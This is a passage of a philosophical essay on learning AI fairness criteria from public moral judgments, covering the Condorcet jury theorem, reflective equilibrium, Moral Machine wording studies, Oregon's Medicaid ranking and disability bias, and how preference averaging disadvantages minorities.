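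A better defence is that people who favour learned criteria usually have an unstated bridge premise in mind. Lima and Cha (2021), in *Descriptive AI Ethics*, want surveys to inform the debate about who is responsible when AI causes harm. They call an understanding of public opinion vital to successful deployment, which is a claim about consequences. They also hold that the people most affected must have a say in how AI is designed and regulated, which sounds more like a claim about rights. Neither claim commits the fallacy, but the two could support different policies. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, is more explicit, arguing that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than to identify the true moral principles.

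At least four bridge premises could do the work:

- People's judgments make things fair, so there is nothing else for a criterion to get right.
- People's judgments are evidence of what is fair.
- People have a right to decide which criterion governs them.
- A criterion that people accept works better than one they reject.

These claims have different implications when a majority holds a view that looks mistaken. If people's judgments make things fair, the majority cannot be mistaken, but if they are only evidence of what is fair, we can discount them when we have reason to suspect prejudice or confusion. If the public has a right to decide, that might include a right to decide badly. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) approaches the claim about this right from disagreement, arguing that disagreement makes us unsure what an AI ought to do and so leaves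 a gap in the justification for any particular choice. If the public's judgments matter because a system needs public acceptance, the majority's view counts because of how people will behave if the system ignores it. The claims about evidence and the right to decide need a longer discussion, but the other two can be tested here.

### Can judgments make something fair?

The most direct version is relativism, the view that what is fair in a society is whatever most of its members judge fair. Hume offers this view partial support. Just before the paragraph on "is" and "ought", he compares virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which the science of his day held to be perceptions in the mind, not qualities of objects. On his account, to call an action vicious is to express a feeling of blame that comes from one's own nature. If that is right, people who survey moral feelings are at least studying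 the right thing. But Hume is explaining what one person means by calling something vicious. He does not explain there why the feelings of 60% of a population should settle what is fair for the other 40%.

Relativism also makes disagreement hard to understand. Moore objected that if "this is good" only reports the speaker's approval, two people who seem to disagree can both be right. A similar problem arises if "fair" means "what most people here judge fair". Someone in the minority who calls the majority's rule unfair would then be wrong about what most people think, even though they may know the poll results. And if they won people over, the rule would become unfair once its support fell below half, even if nothing about the rule or its effects had changed.

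Anyone who builds a system on the relativist view that people's judgments make an outcome fair also has to say which way of combining those judgments determines what is fair. Layard and Oparina combined the same answers in two ways and got different criteria. They did not ask respondents which way to use, and combining the answers to that question would require another aggregation rule.

Some writers doubt that there are objective facts about fairness for a criterion to match. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that researchers who try to measure how ethical an AI system is assume such facts without justification. They would rather ask whose values a system has, since values always belong to someone. Their argument is a good reason to deny that matching a survey makes a criterion correct. But it gives little reason to follow the survey,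 because if there are no facts about what is fair, the engineers who would otherwise have chosen the criterion cannot be wrong about fairness any more than the public can.

Constructivism is more promising. On this view, fairness depends on people's judgments, but only those they would make under suitable conditions. John Rawls, the best-known constructivist, held that fair principles for a society are the ones people would choose without knowing what place they would have in it. A constructivist can therefore call slavery unfair even in a society that approved of it, because people would be very unlikely to agree to it if they might turn out to be slaves.

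However, ordinary surveys do not record judgments made under these conditions. Some of Cooper and colleagues' gambles came closer, because people chose without knowing what place in society they would occupy, and their answers differed a good deal from those in Layard and Oparina's survey. A constructivist might reasonably prefer the gambles, but even those are hypothetical choices by people who know who they are. Real answers can at most be evidence of what people would choose under the right conditions. So although constructivism is much easier to defend than relativism, it supports learned criteria only when combined with the claim that judgments are evidence.

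### Does an accepted rule work better?

According to the argument from acceptance, people cooperate more readily with a rule that matches their judgments of fairness, their cooperation improves the results, and an AI ought to use the rule with the best results. This argument doesn't require the public to be right about fairness, and much of it can be tested.

In some cases, people's judgments clearly do help tell us what an AI ought to do. Kim and colleagues give the example of a car joining a busy road. In some countries, drivers expect others to pull out without waiting for a gap, and they make allowances. Elsewhere, drivers consider this wrong, so nobody expects it and doing it could cause an accident. A self-driving car should therefore behave differently in the two places, and a survey of local opinion could help its designers work out how. Kim and colleagues accept this, but add that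 people's views alone do not determine what the car should do. The views matter here because they affect what happens when the car pulls out.

Allocating scarce goods is often less like this, partly because the people whose judgments went into a rule may not be the ones who have to make it work. If the federal agency was right that the lung score led procurement organisations to skip candidates more often, the score did not get the cooperation it needed, even though it was close to the transplant community's judgments.

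The argument also gives more weight to people who could cause more trouble. Volunteers who drive for 412 Food Rescue can stop if they dislike where the food goes, while a family that depends on the food mostly has to take what arrives. A system designed purely for acceptance would therefore have more reason to satisfy the volunteers. The argument gives almost no reason to listen to a minority that is too small or too poor to disrupt anything.

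It is also unclear what "works better" means. In the lung simulations, the weights closer to the community's answers led to more deaths on the waiting list but a slightly lower death rate after transplant. To claim that those weights worked better overall, someone would have to weigh these results against each other and against whatever acceptance added, which is the sort of judgment the learned criterion was supposed to supply. The argument from acceptance cannot by itself be used to choose between competing ideas of fairness. It is strongest when people already agree on what counts as a good result and public expectations affect whether they get it, as with the traffic.

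### Judging facts and judging violations

Even with a good bridge premise, a developer could collect the wrong judgments. The developer might ask people only about facts and have a computer apply the rule, because facts seem less open to bias. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people to apply the rule themselves.

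The researchers wrote four imaginary codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's dog rules, and guidelines for forum comments. Each code listed three features, and anything with at least one of them broke the code. The dog rules, for example, banned dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments. They recruited 3,373 people in total from the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

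One group, who never saw the code, said which of the three features each item had, and the researchers worked out from their answers whether the item broke the code. Another group read the code, said whether each item broke it, and then said which features justified their answer. Twenty people in each group judged each item. Logically, the two procedures should give the same result, because the code mentions only those features.

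People found fewer violations when they judged violations directly. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. So if 11 out of 20 people said a dog was large, one might expect only seven or eight out of 20 in the other group to say it broke the rules, which would reverse the majority decision. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and for about 63% of the meals that people found hardest to agree on.

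Lack of context among the people who judged features does not fully explain the gap. A skirt might seem short for an office but not for a party, so the researchers told a third group what the judgments were for, for instance that the clothes should be suitable for an office or school. A significant gap remained for all four codes. It also made no significant difference whether the researchers asked about breaking the code or complying with it. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgment could hurt someone. For example, an owner could lose their home if someone wrongly says that their medium-sized dog breaks the rules, whereas merely calling the dog large does no harm. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

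The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of answer and checked them against people's direct judgments of new items. The models trained on features were less accurate and more likely to report violations where people saw none. A landlord who used one would turn away dogs that most people would have let in. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training answers or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For the forum comments, a larger model raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and training the smaller model on direct judgments raised it by about 5.5, though results for comments varied considerably between training runs.

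The sizes of these gaps may not carry over to other settings. The codes were invented, the participants were online workers, and the researchers had picked items that arguably had at least one of the features. But the result is a warning to anyone who fits a fairness criterion to answers about something other than fairness. If people rate how ill two patients are and a formula turns those ratings into a ranking, it may differ from the ranking they would have given if asked who should get the lung. In the transplant community's exercise, people judged which considerations mattered more in the abstract, and they might have ranked particular patients differently.

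Training on direct judgments does not close Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" either. "Eight people out of twenty said that this dog broke the rules" is still a descriptive claim. The model trained on such answers was better at predicting how people apply a code, but nobody in the experiment had to say whether a building ought to ban large dogs.

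## Are public judgments evidence of what is fair?

One reason to treat people's judgments as evidence of what is fair is that a large group seems more likely to be right than a few engineers, because individual mistakes might cancel out. The best-known mathematical argument for trusting a majority dates from 1785.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet imagined a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose every member has the same chance, above 50%, of choosing the correct answer, and that they err independently, so that one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. For an odd number n of voters who are each right with probability q, the majority is right with probability

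P = Σ C(n, k) q^k (1 − q)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure is about 97.9%.

When people are more often wrong than right, the same arithmetic makes the majority less reliable than one person chosen at random. If each of the 101 is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2.1% of the time.

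People are better at some questions than others, which can make a majority less accurate than one person. Adding respondents removes the errors that differ from person to person but magnifies the ones they share. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, perhaps because of a common prejudice. Each person is then right 60% of the time on average. But a majority vote among 101 people gets practically all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, so it is right about 51% of the time overall.

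People's moral judgments are rarely independent, because they get their views from the same schools, religions and newspapers. If 101 people each copied their answer from one of three newspapers, with about a third of them reading each, the majority would be no more reliable than a vote among the three newspapers. If each newspaper were independently right 60% of the time, the majority would be right 64.8% of the time, compared with 97.9% if all 101 people judged independently with the same accuracy.

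Accuracy is harder still to establish. Researchers can measure how well people guess the weight of an ox or next year's inflation because the correct answer eventually becomes known. Nobody has a list of correct answers about fairness to check the public's judgments against, and anyone who did could build the criterion from it without a survey. History offers a partial check, since majorities have been wrong about slavery, but we can say so only by relying on our own present judgments, whose reliability is also in question. Critics can't show that people are right less than half the time either. Under the theorem, then, the value of public judgments depends on how often people are right, which nobody knows.

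### Considered judgments and raw ones

John Rawls proposed a method, called reflective equilibrium, for improving moral judgments without a list of correct answers. A person compares their judgments about particular cases with general principles and adjusts both until they fit together. Suppose someone believes that donor lungs should always go to the patient who would gain the most years of life. They imagine a 60-year-old who will die this week without a transplant, and a 30-year-old who can safely wait a year but would gain slightly more years. If they feel sure that the older patient should come first, they might amend the principle to account for urgency. But if they realise they were picturing their own father, they might give up the judgment instead. Rawls called the equilibrium "wide" when the person has also considered rival principles and relevant background theories, such as theories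 of human psychology.

The method starts from considered judgments, which *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* (Gustavsson and Lindblom, 2023) describes as judgments that a person has strong faith in, makes with the relevant information, and does not hold mainly out of self-interest or prejudice. An unfiltered answer may reflect only a mood or a misreading of the question, and a principle that someone adjusts to fit it will have the same fault. In terms of Condorcet's theorem, filtering out such answers should make each person's judgments more accurate and remove some of the errors people share.

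A confident, well-informed and coherent set of views can still be false. A slave owner could have held such views in favour of slavery, and would have been badly placed to notice that self-interest explained them. Gustavsson and Lindblom draw here on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose historical studies of abolition suggest that people find such biases very difficult to avoid when they reason without input from people in other social positions. This is one reason to think surveys could help, since they can reach people a philosopher would never meet.

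### Miller against Swift

The political philosopher David Miller made a stronger case for popular beliefs in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999). Miller thought a theory of justice should bring out the structure behind what people already believe, while correcting their factual errors and contradictions. Rawls had asked readers to consult their own considered judgments. Miller asked how people could tell whether a judgment was considered or just a quirk of their upbringing without finding out whether others shared it. He also used social scientists' findings to argue that people apply different principles in different relationships, such as need within a family and desert at work, which a theorist looking for a single principle would miss.

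Adam Swift, another political philosopher, objected in *Public Opinion and Political Philosophy* (1999) that the popularity of a belief is no reason to think it true. He argued that a belief should be judged by the quality of the reasons behind it, and that assessing those reasons is the philosopher's job. He accepted that public opinion matters in other ways, above all because it limits what a democratic government can do. Miller's procedure also requires somebody to decide which popular beliefs are confusions to correct and which are insights to keep, and a survey of the same beliefs cannot settle that.

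Swift seems right that agreement alone proves little, especially when people share their sources. But Miller's question about quirks of upbringing still matters. If I am confident that a rule is fair and then learn that most of the people it disadvantages disagree, I have a reason to reconsider, even if I end up keeping my view. Disagreement from people in a different position may well be more informative than agreement from people in mine.

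### Limited jobs for surveys

Gustavsson and Lindblom conclude that surveys of public values cannot determine which principles a health system should adopt, but can help at each stage of reflective equilibrium. For instance, surveys can supply judgments that a principle has to explain, as in an example they take from the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve. Jack has an even chance of developing a condition that would leave him slightly impaired or one that would leave him very severely impaired. He must choose in advance between a drug that would fully cure the milder condition and one that would reduce the worse condition to severe impairment. In the studies that Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite, people were indifferent between the drugs. But when half of a group was going to develop each condition, people strongly preferred to treat the half who would get the worse one.

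The possible levels of health are the same in both cases, so a principle that gives extra weight to people purely because their own health is bad cannot explain the shift. Otsuka and Voorhoeve infer that what matters is being worse off than someone else. One could dispute this inference, but the surveys contributed to the debate.

Gustavsson and Lindblom also want surveys to bring up views that philosophers have not thought of. Interviews and focus groups suit this better than questionnaires that limit people to the researchers' options. They criticise a British survey that asked people to rate 30 features for deciding who gets a ventilator, because it took no steps to separate considered from unconsidered answers. They suggest deliberative polls, in which participants spend a weekend reading arguments for and against a policy and discussing it in small groups. Participants' views become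 better informed and stop fluctuating at random, but not everyone has a weekend free to take part.

They are cautious about using public values to break ties, as Freedman and colleagues did in their simulated kidney exchange. Public values may already have helped shape the principles that produced the tie, so using them again would count them twice. And anyone who appeals to democracy to justify the tiebreaker has to explain why democracy should matter only when everything else is equal. This second worry seems harder to answer than the first, which depends on how the principles came about and may not apply to a rule that maximises the number of transplants.

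### Collective reflective equilibrium in practice

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) proposes a procedure for using public judgments to make policy. Researchers first collect the judgments and check that people understood the questions and had time to think, that the sample represents the population, and that irrelevant changes of wording do not alter the answers. Policymakers, with advice from ethicists, scientists and members of the public, then compare the judgments that pass these checks with several ethical theories. The more theories support a judgment, the more it should influence policy. If all or most reasonable theories reject it, policymakers should ignore it, however popular it is.

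This departs from Rawls in two ways. The judgments come from the public, but other people reflect on them. And the deliberators look for a policy that several theories can support, rather than trying to work out which theory is correct.

Savulescu and colleagues try the procedure on the Moral Machine. The players' preference for saving more lives passes, because utilitarians share it and so would people who had to choose without knowing which person in the accident they would be. Players also preferred to save women over men, but this preference fails because none of the theories Savulescu and colleagues considered supports it. Whether the preferences about age and disability pass remains open. The procedure does not specify how to treat a widespread judgment that some theories support and others reject, and most of the interesting cases are of this kind. A later restatement, *Collective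 Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, concedes that it is "not exactly clear" how to decide whether the theory or the intuition should give way.

The screening may be the weaker part. Savulescu and colleagues judged the Moral Machine answers close enough to considered judgments, partly because people who saw pictures and people who read descriptions gave similar answers. But both groups had to choose which side would die, and an experiment published the year before suggests that this requirement strongly affected the answers.

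### When the survey leaves out an answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should behave when a death is unavoidable. One group had to choose, for instance, between saving men and saving women. The other could also say that the car should treat both equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save the women, but 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

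So nearly everyone rejected the preference that the forced choice seemed to reveal. Savulescu and colleagues' procedure would have required overruling the public on this point on the basis of ethical theory, even though the public agreed with the theories when asked differently.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who had run the Moral Machine, answered in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the new question was slanted too, because two of its options mentioned killing and "treat equally" did not. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral version with 843 Americans, in which the equal-treatment option said the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On gender, 92.6% still chose that option. But Awad and colleagues point out that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

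Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 players who, after the game, had set sliders to show how much each characteristic should count. The middle position, which meant that a characteristic should not count at all, was the most common choice for gender and fitness, for which the game had found only weak preferences. The strong preference for saving the young remained. Social status was the only characteristic on which the slider and game results clearly differed. Players had favoured executives over homeless people in the game, but most often set the slider to treat them equally. The slider answers were not fully independent of the game, because each slider started at a position estimated from the player's earlier choices, though almost everyone moved at least one.

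A more recent experiment leaves the question of age unsettled. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out that "treat them equally" does not tell a car what to do. They gave 102 people impartial options that specified what to do, such as staying on course whoever is in the way, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim. About 90% of answers were impartial when the choice was between a man and a woman, and 74% when it was between a doctor and a homeless person. For a child and an elderly person, the figure was 41%, compared with 77% and 61% under Bigman and Gray's two wordings. Acceptance also varied by rule. Across all the dilemmas, people accepted staying on course 76% of the time and alternating 61%.

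Whether most people want cars to ignore age therefore depends on how researchers describe ignoring it. On gender, a large majority chose impartiality in every version that allowed it. Adding more respondents could not have fixed the forced-choice error, because the question pushed everybody in the same direction. Moral Machine players could show that they thought gender should not count only by deliberately ignoring it from one accident to the next.

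### Asking the same person again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give the same answer when they see the same case again. Their team included three of the researchers from the kidney exchange study. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 cases in each session. Six cases appeared repeatedly, with the patients' positions on the screen and the order of their characteristics shuffled.

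In the larger of the two experiments, with 52 people in the analysis, participants gave their usual answer to easy cases more than 99% of the time. They were less consistent on hard cases. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, could work longer hours and was obese. Participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time overall, and the average participant departed from their own usual choice about one time in seven. Across the controversial cases in both experiments, people changed their answers roughly 10% to 18% of the time. All but five of the 52 changed their answer to at least one repeated case.

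Carelessness does not seem to explain the inconsistent answers, since people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. They were most inconsistent when the rest of their answers suggested that they saw the two patients' claims as nearly equal. This makes it harder to fit a criterion, because close cases reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of possible cases, not much more than the 73% for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement came from the fitting, since models of a simulated person who followed one fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time.

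The samples were small and mostly American, and many recruits dropped out. Kidney patients or doctors might also answer more steadily than people with nothing at stake. If people waver independently of each other, a large survey will average out the wavering and give almost the same percentages every time. But a steady 53% can come from a population in which many people have not made up their minds, and such a result is hard to call a considered judgment.

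### Choosing without knowing who you will be

If self-interest spoils judgments, researchers can try to remove it by putting people behind what Rawls called the veil of ignorance, where they do not know their own position. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this approach in five online experiments with 2,508 participants. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with three bots that appeared to be people. The four players had fields of different richness, and an AI assistant would help some of them. The participant decided whether it should help the worst-off players or maximize the total harvest by helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they decided, while others chose behind the veil and found out afterwards.

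In four of the five experiments, people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst off, with odds between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high as for people who knew their field. Many of them mentioned fairness without prompting, and doing so predicted their choice much better than their attitude to risk or their politics did.

The researchers then gave everyone a new field and asked what they would choose in another round, focusing on people who had benefited from their own principle and would now lose by it. In the largest preregistered test of the basic game, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off stuck with that principle, against 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. Weidinger and colleagues take this as a sign of reflective endorsement. It is some evidence, but the two groups already differed. People who knew they had a poor field had an obvious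 selfish reason to choose help for the worst off, so many of them may never have believed in the principle. The second round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by sticking to a principle.

The experiment where the veil had no significant effect is perhaps the most relevant to learned criteria. The researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", so participants saw only charts of who would get what. Those charts resemble the lists of benefits that people compare when researchers fit a social welfare function. The sample was small, so the experiment may have missed a weak effect. Still, the veil may have little effect on people comparing rows of numbers.

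Like the Moral Machine, the study by Weidinger and colleagues gave people few options. In a classic experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, which *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes in detail, 34 groups of five students could choose from four principles for distributing income. One was to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and this sort of compromise proved popular. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that people might prefer such a mixture for AI too. Their results show that the veil of ignorance makes people more likely to favour the worst off when there are two options, but they don't show what people would choose from a longer list.

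Removing self-interest does not necessarily produce agreement either. The Swiss university UniDistance describes an experiment by Michael Kurschilgen in which some participants had to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance. These participants behaved less selfishly, but their fairness judgments became more polarised because they followed their differing ideals more closely. If this holds generally, better judgments will not always converge on one criterion.

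### Which questions judgments can help with

People agree about some things after discussion. For *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* (2020), Oedingen, Bartling and colleagues held six two-hour focus groups with 31 people in Hanover. The participants thought that sex and financial status should not affect who gets an organ. They wanted both urgency and the chance of success to count, but no group could agree on how to weigh one against the other. Most participants came through a health education programme, so they are not a representative sample of Germans, but the pattern matches the other evidence. Bigman and Gray's respondents were nearly unanimous that a self-driving car should ignore gender, and Boerstler and colleagues' participants gave consistent answers in easy cases but less consistent ones in close cases.

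People's reasons can also be a better guide than their choices alone. In *Allocating health care resources* (Ahlert and Schwettmann, 2017), 162 German students divided treatment time between two patients in 16 situations and then explained their thinking. Those who said they wanted equal improvements in health had chosen the equal division in 66% of the situations, compared with 39% for students in general. But five of the eight who said they had tried to achieve the most health overall had never picked the option that did so. A formula fitted to those five students' choices would contradict their stated aim, and it is not obvious whether to trust the choices or the explanations.

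Public judgments are reasonable evidence about which factors a decision should ignore, if they hold up when the question is reworded, when respondents have time to think, and when respondents' own position changes. They are weaker evidence about which of two legitimate claims should come first, and poor evidence about the exact rate at which to trade one against the other. Even the firmest agreement could be a shared mistake, but it is more trustworthy when the people who would lose under the rule also agree with it.

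Fitting a social welfare function relies most on public judgments where they are least reliable, because its purpose is to find exactly how much more a gain matters when it goes to someone badly off. Layard and Oparina's survey gives some reason to think that such a gain does matter more, meaning that p is below 1, and other studies and several ethical theories support this view. But the survey gives very little reason to prefer their median-based p of 0.52 to their mean-based p of 0.38.

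## How can a learned criterion harm a minority?

A rule is easier to trust when the people who lose under it also accept it, but there may be too few of them to affect a survey's results. A criterion fitted to public judgments can harm such a minority if most respondents are prejudiced. It can also do so when nobody is prejudiced, either because the aggregation rule gives the minority less than its share of influence or because the data record what people chose but not how much they had at stake.

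### Prejudice in Oregon's health plan

Around 1990 the US state of Oregon used public opinion to help rank medical treatments for Medicaid, the federal and state programme that pays for poor people's health care. In 1987 the state had stopped funding most organ transplants, which would have gone to about 11 people a year, and moved the money to prenatal care for more than 1,500 women. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, then died after his family had raised most of the $100,000 he needed for a bone marrow transplant. The publicity made legislators reconsider the whole programme.

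Vachiere (1994), in *Stalled on the Road to Health Care Reform*, describes the plan that followed as a shift from limiting who Medicaid covered to limiting which treatments it covered. An estimated 120,000 uninsured Oregonians had incomes below the federal poverty line but did not qualify for Medicaid. The state proposed to cover nearly everyone below the line and limit costs by paying only for treatments ranked above a cut-off.

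An eleven-member commission of doctors, other health and social workers, and members of the public drew up the ranking. Roggin (1994), in *The "Oregon Plan" and the ADA*, describes the commission's method in detail. In a telephone survey, a random sample of 1,000 residents rated life with various conditions from 0 (death) to 100 (good health). One question described a person who used a wheelchair or walker without help, could not drive or take public transport, and had no other health problems. This condition had one of the three lowest ratings, along with addiction and being confined to a bed or a wheelchair that someone else controlled. The commission also held 47 community meetings to find out what people valued in health care. Of the more than 1,000 people who came, 93% were white and 70% had a college education.

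The commission sorted 709 pairs of conditions and treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories based on what it had heard from the public. Within each category it ranked treatments by net benefit, meaning the patient's expected quality of life with the treatment minus that without it. Medical experts predicted the outcomes, and the survey was used to determine how much each outcome was worth. Some results looked absurd, such as thumb-sucking treatment ranking above AIDS treatment, so the commissioners moved items by hand. The legislature then agreed to pay for the first 587 pairs.

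An invented example shows how low ratings could hurt disabled people. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 for death to 100 for full health, the public rates life in a wheelchair at 50, while wheelchair users rate it at 80. An operation that saves a patient's life and restores full health gains 100 points. An operation that saves the life of a patient who will always need a wheelchair gains only 50 on the public's rating, so it ranks lower. But an operation that enables a wheelchair user to walk gains 50 points on the public's rating and only 20 on the users' own. The public's low rating therefore gives higher priority to cures for disability and lower priority to life-saving treatment for people who will stay disabled.

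Oregon's survey measured the benefits that go into a social welfare function, not how to weigh one person's benefit against another's. Choosing a more egalitarian formula would not have helped. If the state can save only one of the two patients, the possible outcomes are (100, 0) and (0, 50). Every power mean with p above 0 ranks the first outcome higher, and every one with p at or below 0 scores both as 0. An AI system with an excellent rule for distributing benefits could still treat disabled people badly because it had learned from the public what counts as a benefit.

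### The rejection and the revision

Oregon needed federal permission to change its programme, and on 3 August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the head of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), refused it. The Americans with Disabilities Act, which bars public services from discriminating against disabled people, had mostly come into force the week before. In its legal analysis, HHS (1992) found considerable evidence that the ranking was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a non-disabled person's. It objected that the survey had quantified stereotypes, and noted the commission's own finding that people who had experienced a condition thought it less severe than people who had not.

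Oregon's lawyers did not deny that the survey had let in bias, but argued that the bias had only a limited effect on the ranking. HHS replied that, by the state's own figures, replacing every survey rating with the same value (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) would move more than 120 services at least 30 places and one service 161 places. Oregon planned to fund only part of the list, so HHS thought the ratings were likely to affect which conditions the state treated.

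This test cannot show how much of the movement was due to prejudice, because it removes everything the survey contributed, including the reasonable judgment that some symptoms are worse than others. Roggin reports Alexander Capron's objection that a constant rating falsely suggests people would consider all outcomes equally good. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which had also found bias in the survey answers, concluded that the answers had relatively little effect on the final ranking. The figures do establish that biased data could affect a decision about whose treatment the state would pay for.

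Oregon's governor, Barbara Roberts, defended the plan in the *New York Times*, writing that disability groups had helped with the ranking, that it favoured preventing and treating disabilities, and that it would not apply to disabled people until 1993. Sullivan replied in a letter that the delay applied only to people who received one particular federal benefit, and that many disability organisations had written to oppose the plan. Terdal (2024) later submitted the letter to Oregon legislators in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*. Roberts's point about treating disabilities may well have been true, but it doesn't answer the charge because, as the wheelchair example shows, a low rating of disabled life can favour treatments that remove a disability while working against patients whose disability will remain.

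Oregon then dropped the survey. The commission ranked treatments by their ability to prevent death, then by their ability to return patients to a state without symptoms, then by cost. HHS, under a new president, approved the plan on 19 March 1993 with 29 conditions. One required Oregon to stop ranking treatments by whether they left patients without symptoms, because this arguably discriminated against people who could never reach that state. The commission then re-ranked the list by prevention of death and then by cost. It still adjusted the order by hand to reflect what communities valued, such as maternity care, preventive services and comfort for the dying. The public therefore kept some influence over which services mattered but no longer rated other people's lives.

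The dispute continued in 2024, when Terdal, a health consumer advocate, supported a bill to ban the use of quality-adjusted life years in Oregon's ranking. This measure counts a year in poor health as less than a year in good health.

### Would officials have done better?

Someone who favours learned criteria can reply that officials and experts are prejudiced too, and the Oregon case supports this. HHS objected to the commissioners' changes as well as to the survey. The commissioners had moved 40% of the items by at least 50 places, favouring treatments that restored health and independence and moving treatments for "severe or exacerbated conditions" down the list. HHS considered that phrase almost a definition of disability. The list ranked liver transplants for cirrhosis at 366 if alcohol was not the cause and at 690, well below the cut-off, if it was. HHS could find no medical reason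 for the difference.

The commissioners relied partly on the public's values, since "quality of life" and "ability to function" were among those that came from the community meetings, but they chose how to apply them. The preference for outcomes without symptoms looked like a neutral medical standard, and it remained after a revision made solely to remove discrimination.

Both the public and experts can be biased, so the useful comparison is between the ways of finding and correcting each group's bias. Oregon had turned its survey answers into numbers, so analysts could replace them and see how the rankings changed. Nobody can do that with a commissioner's unspoken assumptions. But a commissioner who hears a disabled person's objection can change a ranking the same afternoon, while a fitted formula keeps applying the same ratings until someone refits it. In Oregon, neither the public nor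 the commissioners corrected the problem unprompted; a federal department had to enforce an anti-discrimination law.

### When averaging shortchanges a minority

Removing prejudice from the judgments would not be enough, because the way a system combines them can also disadvantage a minority. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed the method that Noothigattu and colleagues had proposed for self-driving cars, in which a system averages everyone's models into one. One of their results covers the case where everyone reports their views truthfully.

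In this method, each person has a preference vector, a list of weights with one for each feature of an outcome. Suppose a hospital must choose between two patients, and the only features are urgency and expected survival. The majority, 70% of the population, cares only about urgency and has the vector (1, 0). The minority, 30%, cares only about survival and has the vector (0, 1). The average vector is (0.7, 0.3).

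The groups disagree when one patient is more urgent and the other is likelier to survive. In such a contested case the average vector sides with the minority only if the gap in survival is more than 7/3 times the gap in urgency. One might expect a group with 30% of the votes to win 30% of these cases, but it wins fewer. If differences between patients are equally likely to point in any direction, then

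minority's share of contested cases = (angle between the average and the majority's vector) / (angle between the two groups' vectors)

The formula uses angles because only a vector's direction affects which outcome scores higher. The larger the angle between two vectors, the more pairs of outcomes they rank in opposite orders. Here the groups' vectors are 90° apart, so they disagree on half of all pairs. The average vector is about 23.2° from the majority's, which is 25.8% of the 90° between the groups.

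Now suppose the minority also thinks that urgency should count against a patient, perhaps because very ill patients often die anyway. If its vector is at 150° to the majority's, the groups disagree about five pairs in six. The average vector is then only about 18.8° from the majority's, and the minority wins 12.5% of contested cases. Applying the formula to groups of other sizes gives the following shares:

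| Minority's share of the population | Vectors 30° apart | Vectors 90° apart | Vectors 150° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.7% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 45% | 44.9% | 43.7% | 36.4% |

When the groups nearly agree, the minority wins almost its proportional share of contested cases. As they move apart, they disagree on more cases and the minority loses a larger fraction of them. Decisions depend only on the direction of the average vector, but much of the minority's weight goes into cancelling part of the majority's vector, which shortens the average without turning it far. If the two groups want exactly opposite things, the minority never wins.

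The model is deliberately simple. It has two groups, everyone in a group has the same vector, and all vectors have the same length, so nobody's views are stronger than anyone else's. People report their weights directly, whereas in practice a system would have to infer them from choices. Feffer and colleagues say the problem persists when views vary within groups, but the exact percentages depend on these assumptions, and especially on the assumption that cases are spread evenly in all directions. If most real disputes involved patients who were slightly more urgent but much less likely to survive, the minority in the first example would win more than 25.8% of them.

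The model also defines a minority by its views. Averaging would not harm an ethnic or religious minority whose members think about urgency and survival much as everyone else does. It is most dangerous for groups whose circumstances have given them different priorities.

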